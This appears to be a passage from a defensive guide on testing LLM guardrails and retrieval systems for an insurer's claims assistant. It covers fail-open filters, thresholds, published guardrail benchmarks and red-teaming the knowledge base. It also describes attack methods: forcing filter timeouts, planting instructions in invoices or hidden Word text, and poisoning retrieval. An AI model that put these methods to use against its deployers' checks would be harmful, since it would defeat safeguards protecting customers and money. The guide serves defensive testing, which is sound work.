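Defaults also change between versions. API7's gateway failed open by default before version 0.11.0, and now it fails closed. An upgrade can also loosen an old configuration. The fail-open setting used to have no effect on keyword guardrails, so someone may have left it on. After the upgrade the setting takes effect, and those guardrails start letting through requests that the gateway cannot read. API7 advises customers to review these entries before they upgrade.

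### When failing open is defensible

Network engineers have long faced this choice. Cisco's *Snort Fail Open vs. Hardware Bypass* describes a setting that either drops traffic or passes it uninspected when the inspection software is busy or down. Some firewalls can carry traffic while switched off, though Palo Alto Networks' *Fail Open* says the feature is off by default.

TrueFoundry offers a mode that blocks violations but ignores guardrail errors. It calls this mode "the safest default" because an outage at the guardrail provider does not take the application down. It reserves the stricter mode for applications that need strict compliance.

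Some illustrative numbers show when this reasoning holds. Suppose the claims assistant gets 10,000 messages a day and its input filter is unavailable for 0.1% of them. Failing closed turns away 10 messages a day. Failing open lets those 10 through unchecked. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, and half of the unchecked attacks win a refund of 200 euros, the expected loss is:

10 × 0.001 × 0.5 × 200 euros = 1 euro a day

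Many companies would pay a euro a day to keep answering customers. But the sum assumes that attacks and outages have nothing to do with each other. Filters can take longer on long messages, as Cloudflare acknowledges about its own. If an attacker can make a message slow enough to time out, every attack coincides with an outage. The 10 attacks that arrive each day then all go unchecked:

10 × 0.5 × 200 euros = 1,000 euros a day

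So the insurer should first find out whether a sender can cause the failure. Failing open is easiest to defend where the sender can't do that and an unchecked request could cause little harm, as in a chatbot that only explains policy terms. It is also reasonable where a second check backs up the first, such as code that compares every refund with the payment records. In Lin's view, availability may come first for a low-risk internal assistant but may not for a regulated data path, and the choice should be explicit, tested and observable in both cases.

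The insurer can make a different choice for each part of the assistant. While the input filter is down, the assistant can keep answering questions about policy terms with its refund and email tools switched off. Customers who are owed money wait an hour, but an attacker who has disabled the filter can't abuse those tools.

### How to find an idle guardrail

The remedy for all five types is to list every route, send a known-positive check down each one, force a timeout, and read the logs.

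A team should list every route, meaning every path by which text reaches the model, comes back from it, or passes to or from a tool. The list should come from the code and the network logs, because the guardrail's settings page shows only the routes that somebody remembered to add. Streamed and unstreamed replies count as separate routes, as do direct calls to a model and calls through an agent. Billing records help to find forgotten routes. If the provider charged for 300,000 model calls last month and the input filter checked 240,000 requests, about 60,000 calls bypassed the filter.

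Operators can test each route by sending a message that the guardrail should block. The blocked word can be any harmless string that no customer would type, such as "bananaphone", which Kong's documentation uses. API7's *Built-in Keyword Guardrails* gives steps for such a check, with one message that should pass and one that the gateway should reject before it calls the model.

Sending a blocked word tests only the word filter. As the Bedrock example showed, the prompt-attack filter can be idle while the word filter works, so each filter needs its own test. For prompt attacks, the vendor's documentation often includes a mild sample attack. One of AWS's samples asks a banking assistant to become a chef and explain how to bake a pizza.

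The test has to enter the application by the same route as a customer's message, a document or a tool result. AWS's *Test your guardrail* describes a test in the management console that shows a trace of what the guardrail recognised, which helps the team see how the filter judges a text. AWS notes elsewhere that the console cannot evaluate only part of a prompt, so this test will not expose a tagging fault. To test retrieval, the team plants the marker in a dummy invoice and asks a question that brings up that invoice. To test the output filter, the team asks a question whose answer contains the marker, because typing the marker into the chat might set off the input filter first. If the reply is streamed, the tester should record the screen, since the marker may appear for a second before the filter removes it.

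A refusal does not prove that the guardrail ran. The filter may be down and failing closed, which means it blocks everything. The tester can check for this by sending a harmless message alongside the marker, since a working filter should let it through. The model may also have refused on its own, and the tester needs the guardrail's own record to rule that out. Bedrock's Converse call returns "guardrail_intervened" as the stop reason, but it returns the same value when the guardrail has only masked a name, so the tester has to open the trace to tell blocking from masking. Kong's default rejection has the same status code as a malformed request, and only the message tells them apart.

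To force a timeout, the team points a test copy of the application, with the live settings, at a guardrail address that never answers and resends the known-positive check. If a normal reply comes back, that route fails open. Lin also recommends testing an unavailable service, an oversized streamed reply and a malformed response, since a product may handle each differently. A customer can't take down the filter inside Azure OpenAI, but the team can feed its own application a recorded response containing Microsoft's error object and check whether the application detects it.

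The tester should check the logs for proof that the filter ran, since "no violations found" may also appear when nothing ran. Bedrock's trace helps because it reports coverage. AWS's *GuardrailCoverage* defines one count for text and another for images. In AWS's example for the Converse call, the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters, covering the user's request but skipping an instruction that the developer had left outside the guardContent block. If the insurer's trace showed 180 of 7,200 characters, the filter would be checking the customer's question and none of the invoices. The trace also contains the original values of anything the guardrail masked, so the team should protect it like customer data.

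API7 records a reason whenever a guardrail fails open, and an alert on that field is worth setting up. But the field also stays empty for uploads on the Files routes and for long streamed replies that the operator chose to release, so an empty field doesn't prove that the gateway screened everything.

### The claims assistant, route by route

Suppose the insurer also has a phone app and a staff portal that both use the claims assistant. The table shows what the procedure might find. A dash means the filter has no role on that route.

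| Route | Input filter | Output filter | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat, customer's message | Blocks the marker, but lets it through during a timeout | – | Error |
| Website chat, streamed reply | – | Runs after the customer has seen the marker | Timing |
| Phone app, customer's message | Does not run | – | Route |
| Phone app, unstreamed reply | – | Blocks the marker, also during a timeout | None |
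| Staff portal, employee's message | Logs the marker and lets it through | – | Action |
| Invoice passages in the prompt | Reads the question and skips the passages | – | Scope |
| Claim record from the lookup tool | Reads the question and skips the record | – | Scope |
| Amount and claim number sent to the refund tool | – | Does not run | Route |
| Email from the assistant | – | Does not run | Route |

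The settings page shows two filters switched on, but only one of the nine routes has a filter that works both in normal conditions and during an outage. Even that route's pass is limited evidence, because the test marker was easy to recognise and the filter may still misjudge harder cases.

Some fixes are small. The developers can connect the phone app to the input filter, switch the staff portal from logging to blocking, and have the website hold each reply until the output filter has cleared it. The repair shops' invoices need more thought, because a filter built for customers' messages may not suit them.

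The refund tool should still come first. A hostile instruction may arrive through the website, the phone app or an invoice, but the money always leaves through that tool. Code that compares each refund with the payment records would therefore protect against faults on all the incoming routes, including any the team failed to list. That code also needs a row in the table and a known-positive check, which would be a request for a refund that a test customer is not owed.

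## How well does a guardrail judge once it does run?

A guardrail that runs on every route still has to tell attacks from customer messages. That is harder than catching a nonsense word like "bananaphone", which any working word filter can do, because real attackers send text that could have come from a customer, and some customer messages look like attacks.

### From a score to a decision

Most guardrails against prompt attacks are classifiers. The classifier gives each text a score, often between 0 and 1, and the guardrail blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more customers.

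The table shows this trade-off for the claims assistant's input filter. All the numbers are invented. The insurer gets 10,000 harmless messages and 10 attacks a day. Half of the missed attacks lead to a refund of 200 euros, so a missed attack costs 100 euros on average. A blocked customer costs 5 euros in staff time.

| Threshold | Attacks missed, of 10 | Harmless messages blocked, of 10,000 | False-positive rate | Cost per day |
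|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 800 | 8% | 4,100 euros |
| 0.5 | 2 | 150 | 1.5% | 950 euros |
| 0.7 | 4 | 40 | 0.4% | 600 euros |
| 0.9 | 7 | 5 | 0.05% | 725 euros |

A threshold of 0.7 costs the least, although it misses four attacks in ten. Even at that threshold, 40 of the 46 messages the filter blocks come from honest customers, because honest customers far outnumber attackers.

The best threshold also depends on the rest of the application. Suppose the insurer adds code that compares every refund with the payment records, and the average cost of a missed attack falls to 10 euros. The daily cost is then 240 euros at a threshold of 0.7 and 95 euros at 0.9, so the insurer can use a more lenient filter.

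*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two common ways to choose a threshold. One maximises the Youden index, which rises with the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless texts let through. In the table, that rule picks 0.3, the most expensive row, because it weights both shares equally even though there are 1,000 harmless messages for each attack. The other sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example, so the guardrail misses none of them. New attacks may still score lower, and one odd example can lower the threshold enough to block hundreds of customers.

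A guardrail's score of 0.9 may not mean a 90% chance that the message is an attack. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared guardrail models' confidence with how often they were right, and found that two of the most accurate classifiers, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, gave less reliable confidence estimates. Some guardrails also leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested one that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. When limited to 1% false positives, it kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

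### Thresholds set on other people's traffic

A team can also set the threshold by first deciding what share of harmless messages it is willing to block. It then scores a sample of harmless messages and picks the threshold that only that share exceeds. This works if the sample resembles what customers write.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal signals, on four models and twelve families of attack. They set each detector's threshold for 5% false positives, using 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions. One detector then flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real chatbot users, depending on the model. At the insurer, that would mean turning away 1,160 to 2,720 customers a day instead of 500.

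Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought false positives back to about 5%, but detection fell. On Llama-2, the same detector's average detection rate across the attack families dropped from 96.5% to 57.0%. With false positives limited to 1%, none of the four detectors averaged more than 41.6% on any model. The insurer could not install these detectors on a model it rents, because they need access to the model's internals. But a simpler detector that reads only the text also exceeded its 5% limit on all four models.

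Vendors and researchers often summarise a classifier by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For one family of attacks on Llama-2, Tehabsim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.942, but the detector caught only 11.4% of those attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. The attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold for the 5.4% rate, which can't be seen from the AUROC.

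A published AUROC may also be too high. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts. When the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin held back a whole collection for testing, it fell to 0.912, and on three other models it fell by between 8 and 16.5 points. A classifier can learn to recognise the collection instead of the attack, for example by treating anything laid out like an office email as harmless. No vendor has trained on the insurer's traffic, so the held-back test is the closer comparison.

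Fomin also tested different thresholds on datasets the classifier had not been trained on. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut false positives from 6.8% to 3.7%, but it also cut the share of indirect injections caught from 66.7% to 53.1%. Ready-made detectors varied far more. One from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless texts, while one from ProtectAI flagged 4.2% of harmless texts but caught only 8% of indirect injections. Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, and was comparing these products with Fomin's own classifier, but the two detectors differ by much more than any plausible bias would explain.

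Some teams build a guardrail by asking a general language model whether a text is an attack, which makes the wording of that question part of the guardrail's configuration. Fomin compared four wordings and found that the share of indirect injections caught ranged from 11% to 93%. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection.

### Retrieved documents and long inputs

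The insurer's input filter skips the repair shops' invoices. Letting it read the whole prompt, documents included, would fix that but can make it judge the customer's question less accurately.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful queries, first alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages attached. Three of the guardrails were versions of Meta's Llama Guard, and two were general OpenAI models prompted to act as guardrails. The query was equally harmful both times, so a reliable guardrail would give the same verdict. On average, the verdict flipped in 10.9% of cases, ranging from 3% to 24%, and 72% of the flips turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

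The researchers also tested the five as output guardrails, on about 54,000 answers from eight models. Verdicts flipped in 8.4% of cases. People checked 150 of those flips and judged 64% to be changes for the worse. Consistency on inputs did not predict consistency on outputs. Llama Guard 4 flipped most often on inputs, but least often of the three Llama Guards on outputs.

With 1,569 harmless queries that sounded dangerous, about 14% of input verdicts flipped, but two thirds of those flips were corrections. She and colleagues conclude that harmless documents make guardrails more likely to return "safe". The effect resembles an unintended rise in the threshold, with fewer false positives and more missed attacks. Two simple remedies helped little. More reasoning reduced one guardrail's flips by about 0.5 percentage points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents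 reduced flips in several cases, but in four of the five input guardrails it raised the share of flips that turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

The queries in this study asked for harmful content, but the insurer worries more about undeserved refunds, so its flip rate could be higher or lower. The insurer can measure this rate without labels by running the same messages through the filter with and without typical invoices and counting how many verdicts change. It can also have the filter check each invoice separately from the question.

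Guardrails can also be less accurate on long texts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a guardrail for harmful content on two models. Its average AUROC was 0.742 on texts of up to 256 tokens (pieces of words) but 0.554, close to guessing, on texts of more than 1,000. An adapted version reached 0.828 on the long texts. *LongGuard* (2026) reports that cutting a long input into chunks helps to restore detection. In She and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, a single passage caused most of the flips and adding more made little difference, so length was probably not the main cause. The claims assistant's test set needs both short and long invoices to show which problem the assistant has.

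### Languages and specialist vocabulary

Guardrail models are now advertised as covering up to 119 languages. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), much of the multilingual training data is machine-translated from English. Tests that use translated prompts may therefore overstate how well a guardrail judges what speakers of those languages write. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Abdullahi and colleagues in which English-centred guardrails did much worse once the prompts were fully adapted to African languages.

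The models behind the guardrails also vary in safety across languages, and they aren't always safest in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts a 2023 experiment in which translating unsafe prompts into languages with little training data raised the rate of successful attacks on one model from under 1% to 79%. But *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22 of 61 model configurations, tested in ten languages, were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The insurer can't assume that its Dutch results will be a little worse than its English ones.

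An industry's everyday vocabulary can also trigger a filter. Insurance customers routinely write about theft, fire, injuries and fraud. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) tested guardrails on 238 harmless questions about legal compliance. A general model with no training for the task flagged 85 of them (35.7%), a conventional classifier flagged 14, and the specialised system the paper introduces flagged one. In finance, *Poly-Guard* (2025) measured average false-positive rates of 9.2% for Amazon's Bedrock guardrail and 58.9% for one version of Llama Guard 3 on the same policy-based prompts.

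A guardrail that does well on the problem it was built for may miss other kinds of attack. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of a curated set of violations, with 9% false positives. It caught 54% of instructions planted to divert an agent from its task, with 10% false positives. Meta built it to recognise harmful content, and a refund request planted in an invoice contains none.

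### The filter and the application around it

In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared 13 versions of guardrails on nine sets of jailbreak attacks. They counted separately how often attacks passed the guardrail and how often they succeeded against guardrail and model together, because the model may refuse an attack that the guardrail misses. They also recorded added delay, graphics memory use and, as a measure of usefulness, false positives on two sets of harmless prompts.

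With no guardrail, the attacks succeeded against the model Llama-3-8B 23.7% of the time on average. These are some of the results:

| Guardrail | Attacks that passed the guardrail | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.7% |
| Perplexity Filter | 95.8% | 23.9% |
| Prompt Guard | 59.7% | 16.3% |
| GuardReasoner, on inputs | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GuardReasoner, on outputs | 14.1% | 14.1% |
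| SmoothLLM | 49.0% | 30.3% |

The two columns can differ widely. Prompt Guard let through all 315 attacks in Bengali, yet only 4.4% succeeded, the same rate as with no guardrail. SmoothLLM, which scrambles some of the characters in a prompt, did worse on average than no guardrail, entirely because of one set of attacks on which the success rate rose from 22.7% to 89.3%.

GuardReasoner had the lowest attack success rate when it checked inputs, but it was among the slowest guardrails and used the most memory. The highest false-positive rate was 22.1%, from a version of another guardrail, SelfDefend, on harmless prompts that look suspicious. For the same detector, checking outputs generally produced fewer false positives than checking inputs but took longer, since the check has to wait for the answer. Wang and colleagues also rank the guardrails by the unweighted average of five measures. Prompt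 Guard comes first because it is fast and lightweight, although it let most attacks through. An insurer that pays out money would weight the measures differently.

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the guardrails on three unnamed large cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research unit of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The testers used the same model on all three platforms, turned every filter to its strictest setting, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts that had worked before. They finished before 10 March 2025, so the platforms have probably changed since.

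| Result | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts the input filter blocked, of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Attacks the input filter blocked, of 123 | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Attacks the model refused, with the input filter off | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Further attacks the output filter blocked | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Attacks that still drew a harmful answer | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Of the 131 harmless prompts it blocked, 95 were mathematics questions, which is a problem for an insurer whose customers ask how it calculated a payment. However, the study tested only the strictest setting, which may mean something different on each platform, and Platform 3 might do better at a milder one. The published counts for Platform 1 are also incomplete, since 65 blocked attacks and 51 missed ones add up to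 116, not 123.

The model refused 109 of the 123 attacks, so a team that tested only the whole application on Platform 1 would hardly notice that the input filter missed more than 40% of the attacks. The insurer can't count on its model to refuse as many, because models learn to refuse requests for malware or violence, whereas the claims assistant exists to handle refund requests.

Both the guardrail and the measurement of it can fail. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested 48 configurations of a small open model. Four optional safety instructions in the system prompt gave 16 combinations, and each ran with no filter, a "mild" filter or a "strict" one. The mild filter replaced answers that scored 0.5 or more for harm, and the strict filter replaced only those that scored 0.8 or more, so the "mild" filter was the stricter one. Abdulkadir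 tested each configuration on 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts.

Jailbreak success stayed between 88% and 100% in the results table, but these rates may overstate how often the settings failed, because the same classifier filtered and graded the answers. The mild filter replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more with a refusal, yet the success rate was still 88% to 90%. If the grading used a similar threshold, the classifier was probably marking refusals as harmful because of the question that came before them. Abdulkadir acknowledges that using one classifier for both jobs introduces bias.

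The experiment is better evidence for its method, an automatic search that found settings about as good as the best of the 48 in roughly an eighth of the time. The insurer could search its own settings the same way, provided it grades each attempt by the payment records rather than by the filter it is tuning.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these figures come from attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can see a refusal and try something else. Fomin cites 2025 work in which Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to get past twelve recent defences.

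In Wang and colleagues' results, using GuardReasoner to check inputs cut the average attack success rate from 15.2% to 3.7%, excluding the one attack that adapts over a whole conversation. That attack succeeded 91% of the time with no guardrail and 92% with GuardReasoner, and its success rate stayed above 90% with 11 of the 13 guardrails. GuardReasoner did stop nearly all attempts using two other attacks, which adapt by revising a single message. A miss rate from a fixed test set is therefore best read as the minimum success rate a persistent attacker would achieve.

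### What to measure on one's own traffic

The insurer needs four rates, and it needs them separately for each language, route and type of attack:

| Level | Missed attacks | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Each guardrail | Attacks it lets through ÷ attacks it inspects | Its false-positive rate |
| Whole application | The attack success rate | Honest customers whom any guardrail stops ÷ honest customers |

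An overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If the filter blocks 60 of 1,000 harmless messages in Polish and 90 of 9,000 in other languages, its overall rate is 1.5%, but its rate for Polish messages is 6%.

The false-positive rate per customer is also higher than the rate per message. With a rate of 1.5% per message, a customer who sends five harmless messages has a 1 − 0.985⁵ ≈ 7.3% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. Often the errors won't be independent. A customer whose claim concerns a stabbing may be blocked at every attempt, while most others are never blocked.

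Before launch, staff can find false positives by running the filter in monitor mode and reading everything it would have blocked. After launch, they should keep reading a sample of blocked messages, because a wrongly blocked customer may give up or phone instead. A link to a human on the refusal page helps the customer and gives the team a record of the mistake.

Reading ordinary traffic is a poor way to find missed attacks. At a threshold of 0.7 in the invented example, 4 attacks a day get through among 9,964 messages, so a random sample of 500 would contain 0.2 of them on average. The team has to send its own attacks and trace each one through the input filter, the model, the tools and the output filter. If the input filter misses an attack but the payment check stops the refund, the log should record both, because the attack would succeed if someone switched the payment check off.

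## How does a team attack its own knowledge base?

Many of the documents in the claims assistant's knowledge base come from people outside the insurer, and neither of the assistant's filters reads them before the model does. A team that tests the knowledge base wants to answer four questions:

1. Can a user retrieve a document that this user may not see?
2. Who can add or change documents, and through which routes?
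3. Does a false statement in a planted document reach an answer?
4. Does an instruction in a planted document change what the assistant does?

Patel (2026), who runs the security firm Redfox, advises testing permissions first. A permissions failure can give a user someone else's contract, whereas a jailbreak often produces text the attacker could have found elsewhere.

### Testing who can retrieve what

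Answering from retrieved documents is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The application usually turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for passages with similar embeddings. Similarity doesn't indicate whether a user has permission to see a document, so a separate control has to exclude the documents they may not see.

To test whether one customer can retrieve another's documents, the team creates two customers, Vos and Nowak, and puts a letter with a unique marker in Nowak's file. A tester logs in as Vos and asks questions that the letter would answer best, then logs in as Nowak and repeats them. If the assistant can't find the letter for Nowak either, the search is broken, and the result for Vos doesn't show whether the access controls work.

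The team needs to check for leaks outside the reply too because, as Patel points out, the model may refuse to discuss a document while the list of sources beside the reply shows the document's title and a snippet. The log of retrieved passages is the best evidence, because a forbidden passage that reached the model once may appear in the next reply.

The team should also find out where the permission filter gets the user's identity. Patel's firm reports that its most common critical finding is a filter that the user's own browser supplies or the application enforces inconsistently. If the browser sends a customer number with the question, the tester logs in as Vos and changes the number to Nowak's. A sound application either rejects the request or ignores the number and uses the identity from the login.

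Conversations with several participants need a separate test. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that retrieval has to respect the permissions of everyone in the interaction. An adjuster at the insurer may be allowed to read a fraud report, but the assistant should not quote it in a chat that the repair shop can also read.

The database seems to be the most reliable place for the filter. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect RAG systems, cites an experiment by Budigi and Sirigiri with row-level security, in which the database decides which records a user may read. Leakage between customers sharing a system fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. In another study in the survey, a filter for confidential material had a recall of only 74.35% when users didn't name the project they were asking about. A database rule still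 depends on correct labels. If a clerk files Nowak's letter under Vos, the rule will let Vos read it, so the team should check a sample of labels by hand.

Permissions also change. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes weaknesses in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's files. According to The Stack, one is that data from a deleted document can stay in a cache and reach the wrong people. The tester should therefore delete Nowak's letter, or withdraw somebody's access to it, and repeat the questions a minute, an hour and a day later.

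### Mapping who can write

An attacker who wants to plant a document needs a way in. The insurer's map might look like this, with invented entries:

| Route into the knowledge base | Who can write to it | Check before the text becomes searchable |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice portal | 600 repair shops | Virus scan |
| Claim attachments | Any customer | Virus scan |
| Closed support tickets | Anyone who emails the insurer | None |
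| Shared drive with policy terms | 140 employees | None |
| Pages crawled from car makers' websites | The car makers | None |
| The search index itself | Four developers and one service account | None |

A virus scan won't catch a hostile sentence in an invoice, because the sentence contains no malicious code. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) lists support tickets and product reviews among the legitimate channels an attacker can use. Tickets are easy to forget because people don't usually think of them as publishing.

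Attacks can also arrive through calendars and inboxes. Noma Security found a flaw it named GeminiJack in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for searching company data. An outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee a document, a calendar invitation or an email, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. SC Media reports that Noma told Google in June 2025 and that the two companies had resolved the problem by November.

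The last row of the map matters because of an attack on Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. On 28 February 2026, the security company CodeWall attacked it with an autonomous agent that, according to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, started with only a domain name. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) reports that the agent found 22 interfaces that required no login and exploited SQL injection, an old kind of database flaw, to get read and write access to the production database in under two hours. The agent could have changed any of the database's 3.68 million knowledge base passages and 95 system prompts. McKinsey reported no evidence that anyone had accessed client data beyond the researchers' test.

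An attacker with that access would not have needed to disguise an invoice, so the insurer's team should include ordinary penetration testing of the database and its interfaces.

### "Our internal documents are trusted"

Promptfoo's *How to red team RAG applications* observes that many organisations treat their knowledge base as trusted. At the insurer, that would mean trusting 600 repair shops and everyone who has ever emailed support.

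A document written by a colleague may contain text the colleague never saw. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* describes a 2026 demonstration in which the data scientist Håkon Måløy hid instructions in a Word file as small white text on a white background. When Copilot used that file to draft a quarterly report, it halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the new report, so an honest employee was now the author of a malicious document. Microsoft released two mitigations and says it has addressed the findings, but Måløy could still reproduce the attack when the details became public.

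CodeWall, Noma and Måløy demonstrated weaknesses and did not report thefts, so these cases don't show how often criminals plant documents. Honest mistakes are another reason to test. If a 2022 leaflet lists an old excess of 150 euros and the current policy lists 250, the assistant has to choose between them. A team can test whether it chooses well by planting a false statement.

The objection holds for some knowledge bases. If two people maintain 30 pages of policy terms and nothing else can write to the index, a permission test and a review of each change may be enough.

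### Planting documents, step by step

The team does most of this work on a copy of the application, so that no customer receives a planted answer.

1. **Copy the store.** The copy needs the documents, the index, the permission labels and the live search settings. The team replaces the email and payment connections with dummies, and protects the copy as carefully as the original because it contains customers' data.
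2. **Take a baseline.** A script asks a few hundred ordinary questions, preferably from real chat logs, and saves the answers. Some will be wrong before anybody plants anything.
3. **Write the documents.** One contains a false statement and another an instruction, such as adding a nonsense word to the reply. A third covers the same topic but is accurate and harmless, to show whether an extra document changes the answers by itself.
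4. **Send them in by the mapped routes.** The tester uploads the dummy invoice through a test version of the portal instead of writing it straight into the index. Patel notes that text extractors differ in whether they keep comments, hidden text and image descriptions, so the tester should check what arrived.
5. **Ask the same questions again.** The questions stay innocent, and the script asks each one several times because models vary their answers.
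6. **Record every stage.** For each question, the log should hold the retrieved passages, the model's draft reply, the guardrails' decisions and the reply the customer would have seen. Promptfoo's sample code returns the retrieved documents along with the answer for this purpose.
7. **Remove the documents** and confirm that they are gone.

The instruction test shows only that text in a document can steer the assistant. A model that adds a nonsense word when a document tells it to might still refuse to do something harmful. The next section covers instructions that make the assistant use its tools.

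### The chain from document to customer

A planted document does harm only if the application retrieves it, the model follows it, and no guardrail stops the result:

success = P(retrieved) × P(followed, given retrieved) × P(not blocked, given followed)

Suppose the insurer plants a dummy invoice saying that customers should pay their excess into a new bank account. The account number is the marker. It belongs to the insurer, which has never published it, and it has a valid format, so the output filter ought to mask it. The team asks 200 questions about paying the excess through the phone app, where the output filter works. These results are invented:

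- The application retrieves the invoice for 80 of the 200 questions, or 40%.
- In 24 of those 80 cases, or 30%, the model tells the customer to use the new account.
- The output filter masks the number in 6 of the 24 replies and misses it in 18, or 75%.

The success rate is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.75 = 9%, which matches 18 out of 200. If 50 customers a day ask about paying their excess, four or five get the wrong account number each day until somebody finds the invoice.

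The breakdown is more useful than the 9% because each fix works on a different factor:

| Fix | Factor it lowers | Change | New success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search an invoice only for questions about that claim | Retrieved | 40% to 5% | 1.1% |
| Use a model that relies less on a single document | Followed | 30% to 15% | 4.5% |
| Allow only published account numbers in replies | Not blocked | 75% to 5% | 0.6% |

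Together, the three fixes would bring the rate down to about 0.04% if each percentage stayed the same with the other fixes in place, but the percentages may change. Once the application searches an invoice only for questions about that claim, the invoice will be more relevant when it appears, and the model may follow it more often. The team has to rerun the test after the fixes instead of multiplying the old numbers.

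The first factor also depends heavily on the attacker's skill. To get a pessimistic figure, the team can put the invoice directly into the model's input, which sets P(retrieved) to 1. The success rate is then 0.30 × 0.75 = 22.5%, if the model treats the invoice the same way on the other 120 questions. Promptfoo describes this kind of simulated context, which is quick to set up but doesn't test the intake routes or the search.

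### What researchers have measured

Research on poisoned retrieval largely starts with *PoisonedRAG*, in which Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set out the first two factors as conditions for a successful attack. They chose 100 questions from each of three public collections and planted five passages per question, each made of the question followed by text supporting a false answer. With a store of 2.7 million passages to retrieve from, the model PaLM 2 gave the false answer to 97% of the questions.

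Tests of each part alone show why both conditions matter. Passages that contained only the question always came up in the search but led to the false answer just 3% of the time. With only the false text, the search found 48% of the planted passages, and the attack succeeded for 69% of the questions.

The 97% figure comes from a harsh test, because the attackers had planted five passages and the application retrieved five, so the model often received only planted text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses only one planted text per question, which is closer to a single bad invoice among good ones.

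In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) also planted one document per question, using 921 questions for which the search normally found a correct passage. The tests ran on GPT-5-mini, a newer model. One version of the document was a plain, false, encyclopedia-style paragraph. The other opened with the question and called rival sources outdated. Korn tried both on several designs. The simple one searches once and answers from ten passages, the agentic one lets the model decide when to search again, and the recursive one has the model write code to work through about 2,600 passages. Without a planted document, all three answered about 92% of the questions correctly.

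| Planted document | Design | Retrieved | Followed, once retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Simple | 61.5% | 52.1% | 32.8% |
| Plain | Agentic | 61.5% | 17.1% | 11.4% |
| Plain | Recursive | 94.5% | 18.9% | 18.7% |
| Crafted | Simple | About 100% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Crafted | Agentic | About 100% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| Crafted | Recursive | About 100% | 27.0% | 27.0% |

The overall rates for the plain document are slightly higher than the product of the two factors, presumably because the model sometimes gave the false answer without having retrieved the document. The plain document also serves as a proxy for an outdated leaflet, and it led the simple design to give the false answer on nearly a third of the questions. The recursive design retrieved the document more often than the simple one did but followed it far less often, so a high retrieval rate alone is not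 a reason to reject a design. The recursive design also took a median of 79.5 seconds per answer, compared with 6.4 for the simple design and 11.0 for the agentic one, and few customers would wait that long in a chat.

For *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in 11 public collections. Ordinary questions never retrieved these instructions, which were unrelated to the questions' topics. This is consistent with Korn's result, because Korn's false paragraph answered the question. After Chang and colleagues added a short prefix tuned to the question, the search found the planted text nearly every time in most collections. The size of the collection made no visible difference, but a question was protected when many genuine documents closely matched it.

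The insurer should therefore test topics it has few documents on, such as a rarely sold policy for horse trailers. Small stores may be especially exposed. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one planted rule made up 1.6% of the store, and about 85% of prompts retrieved it.

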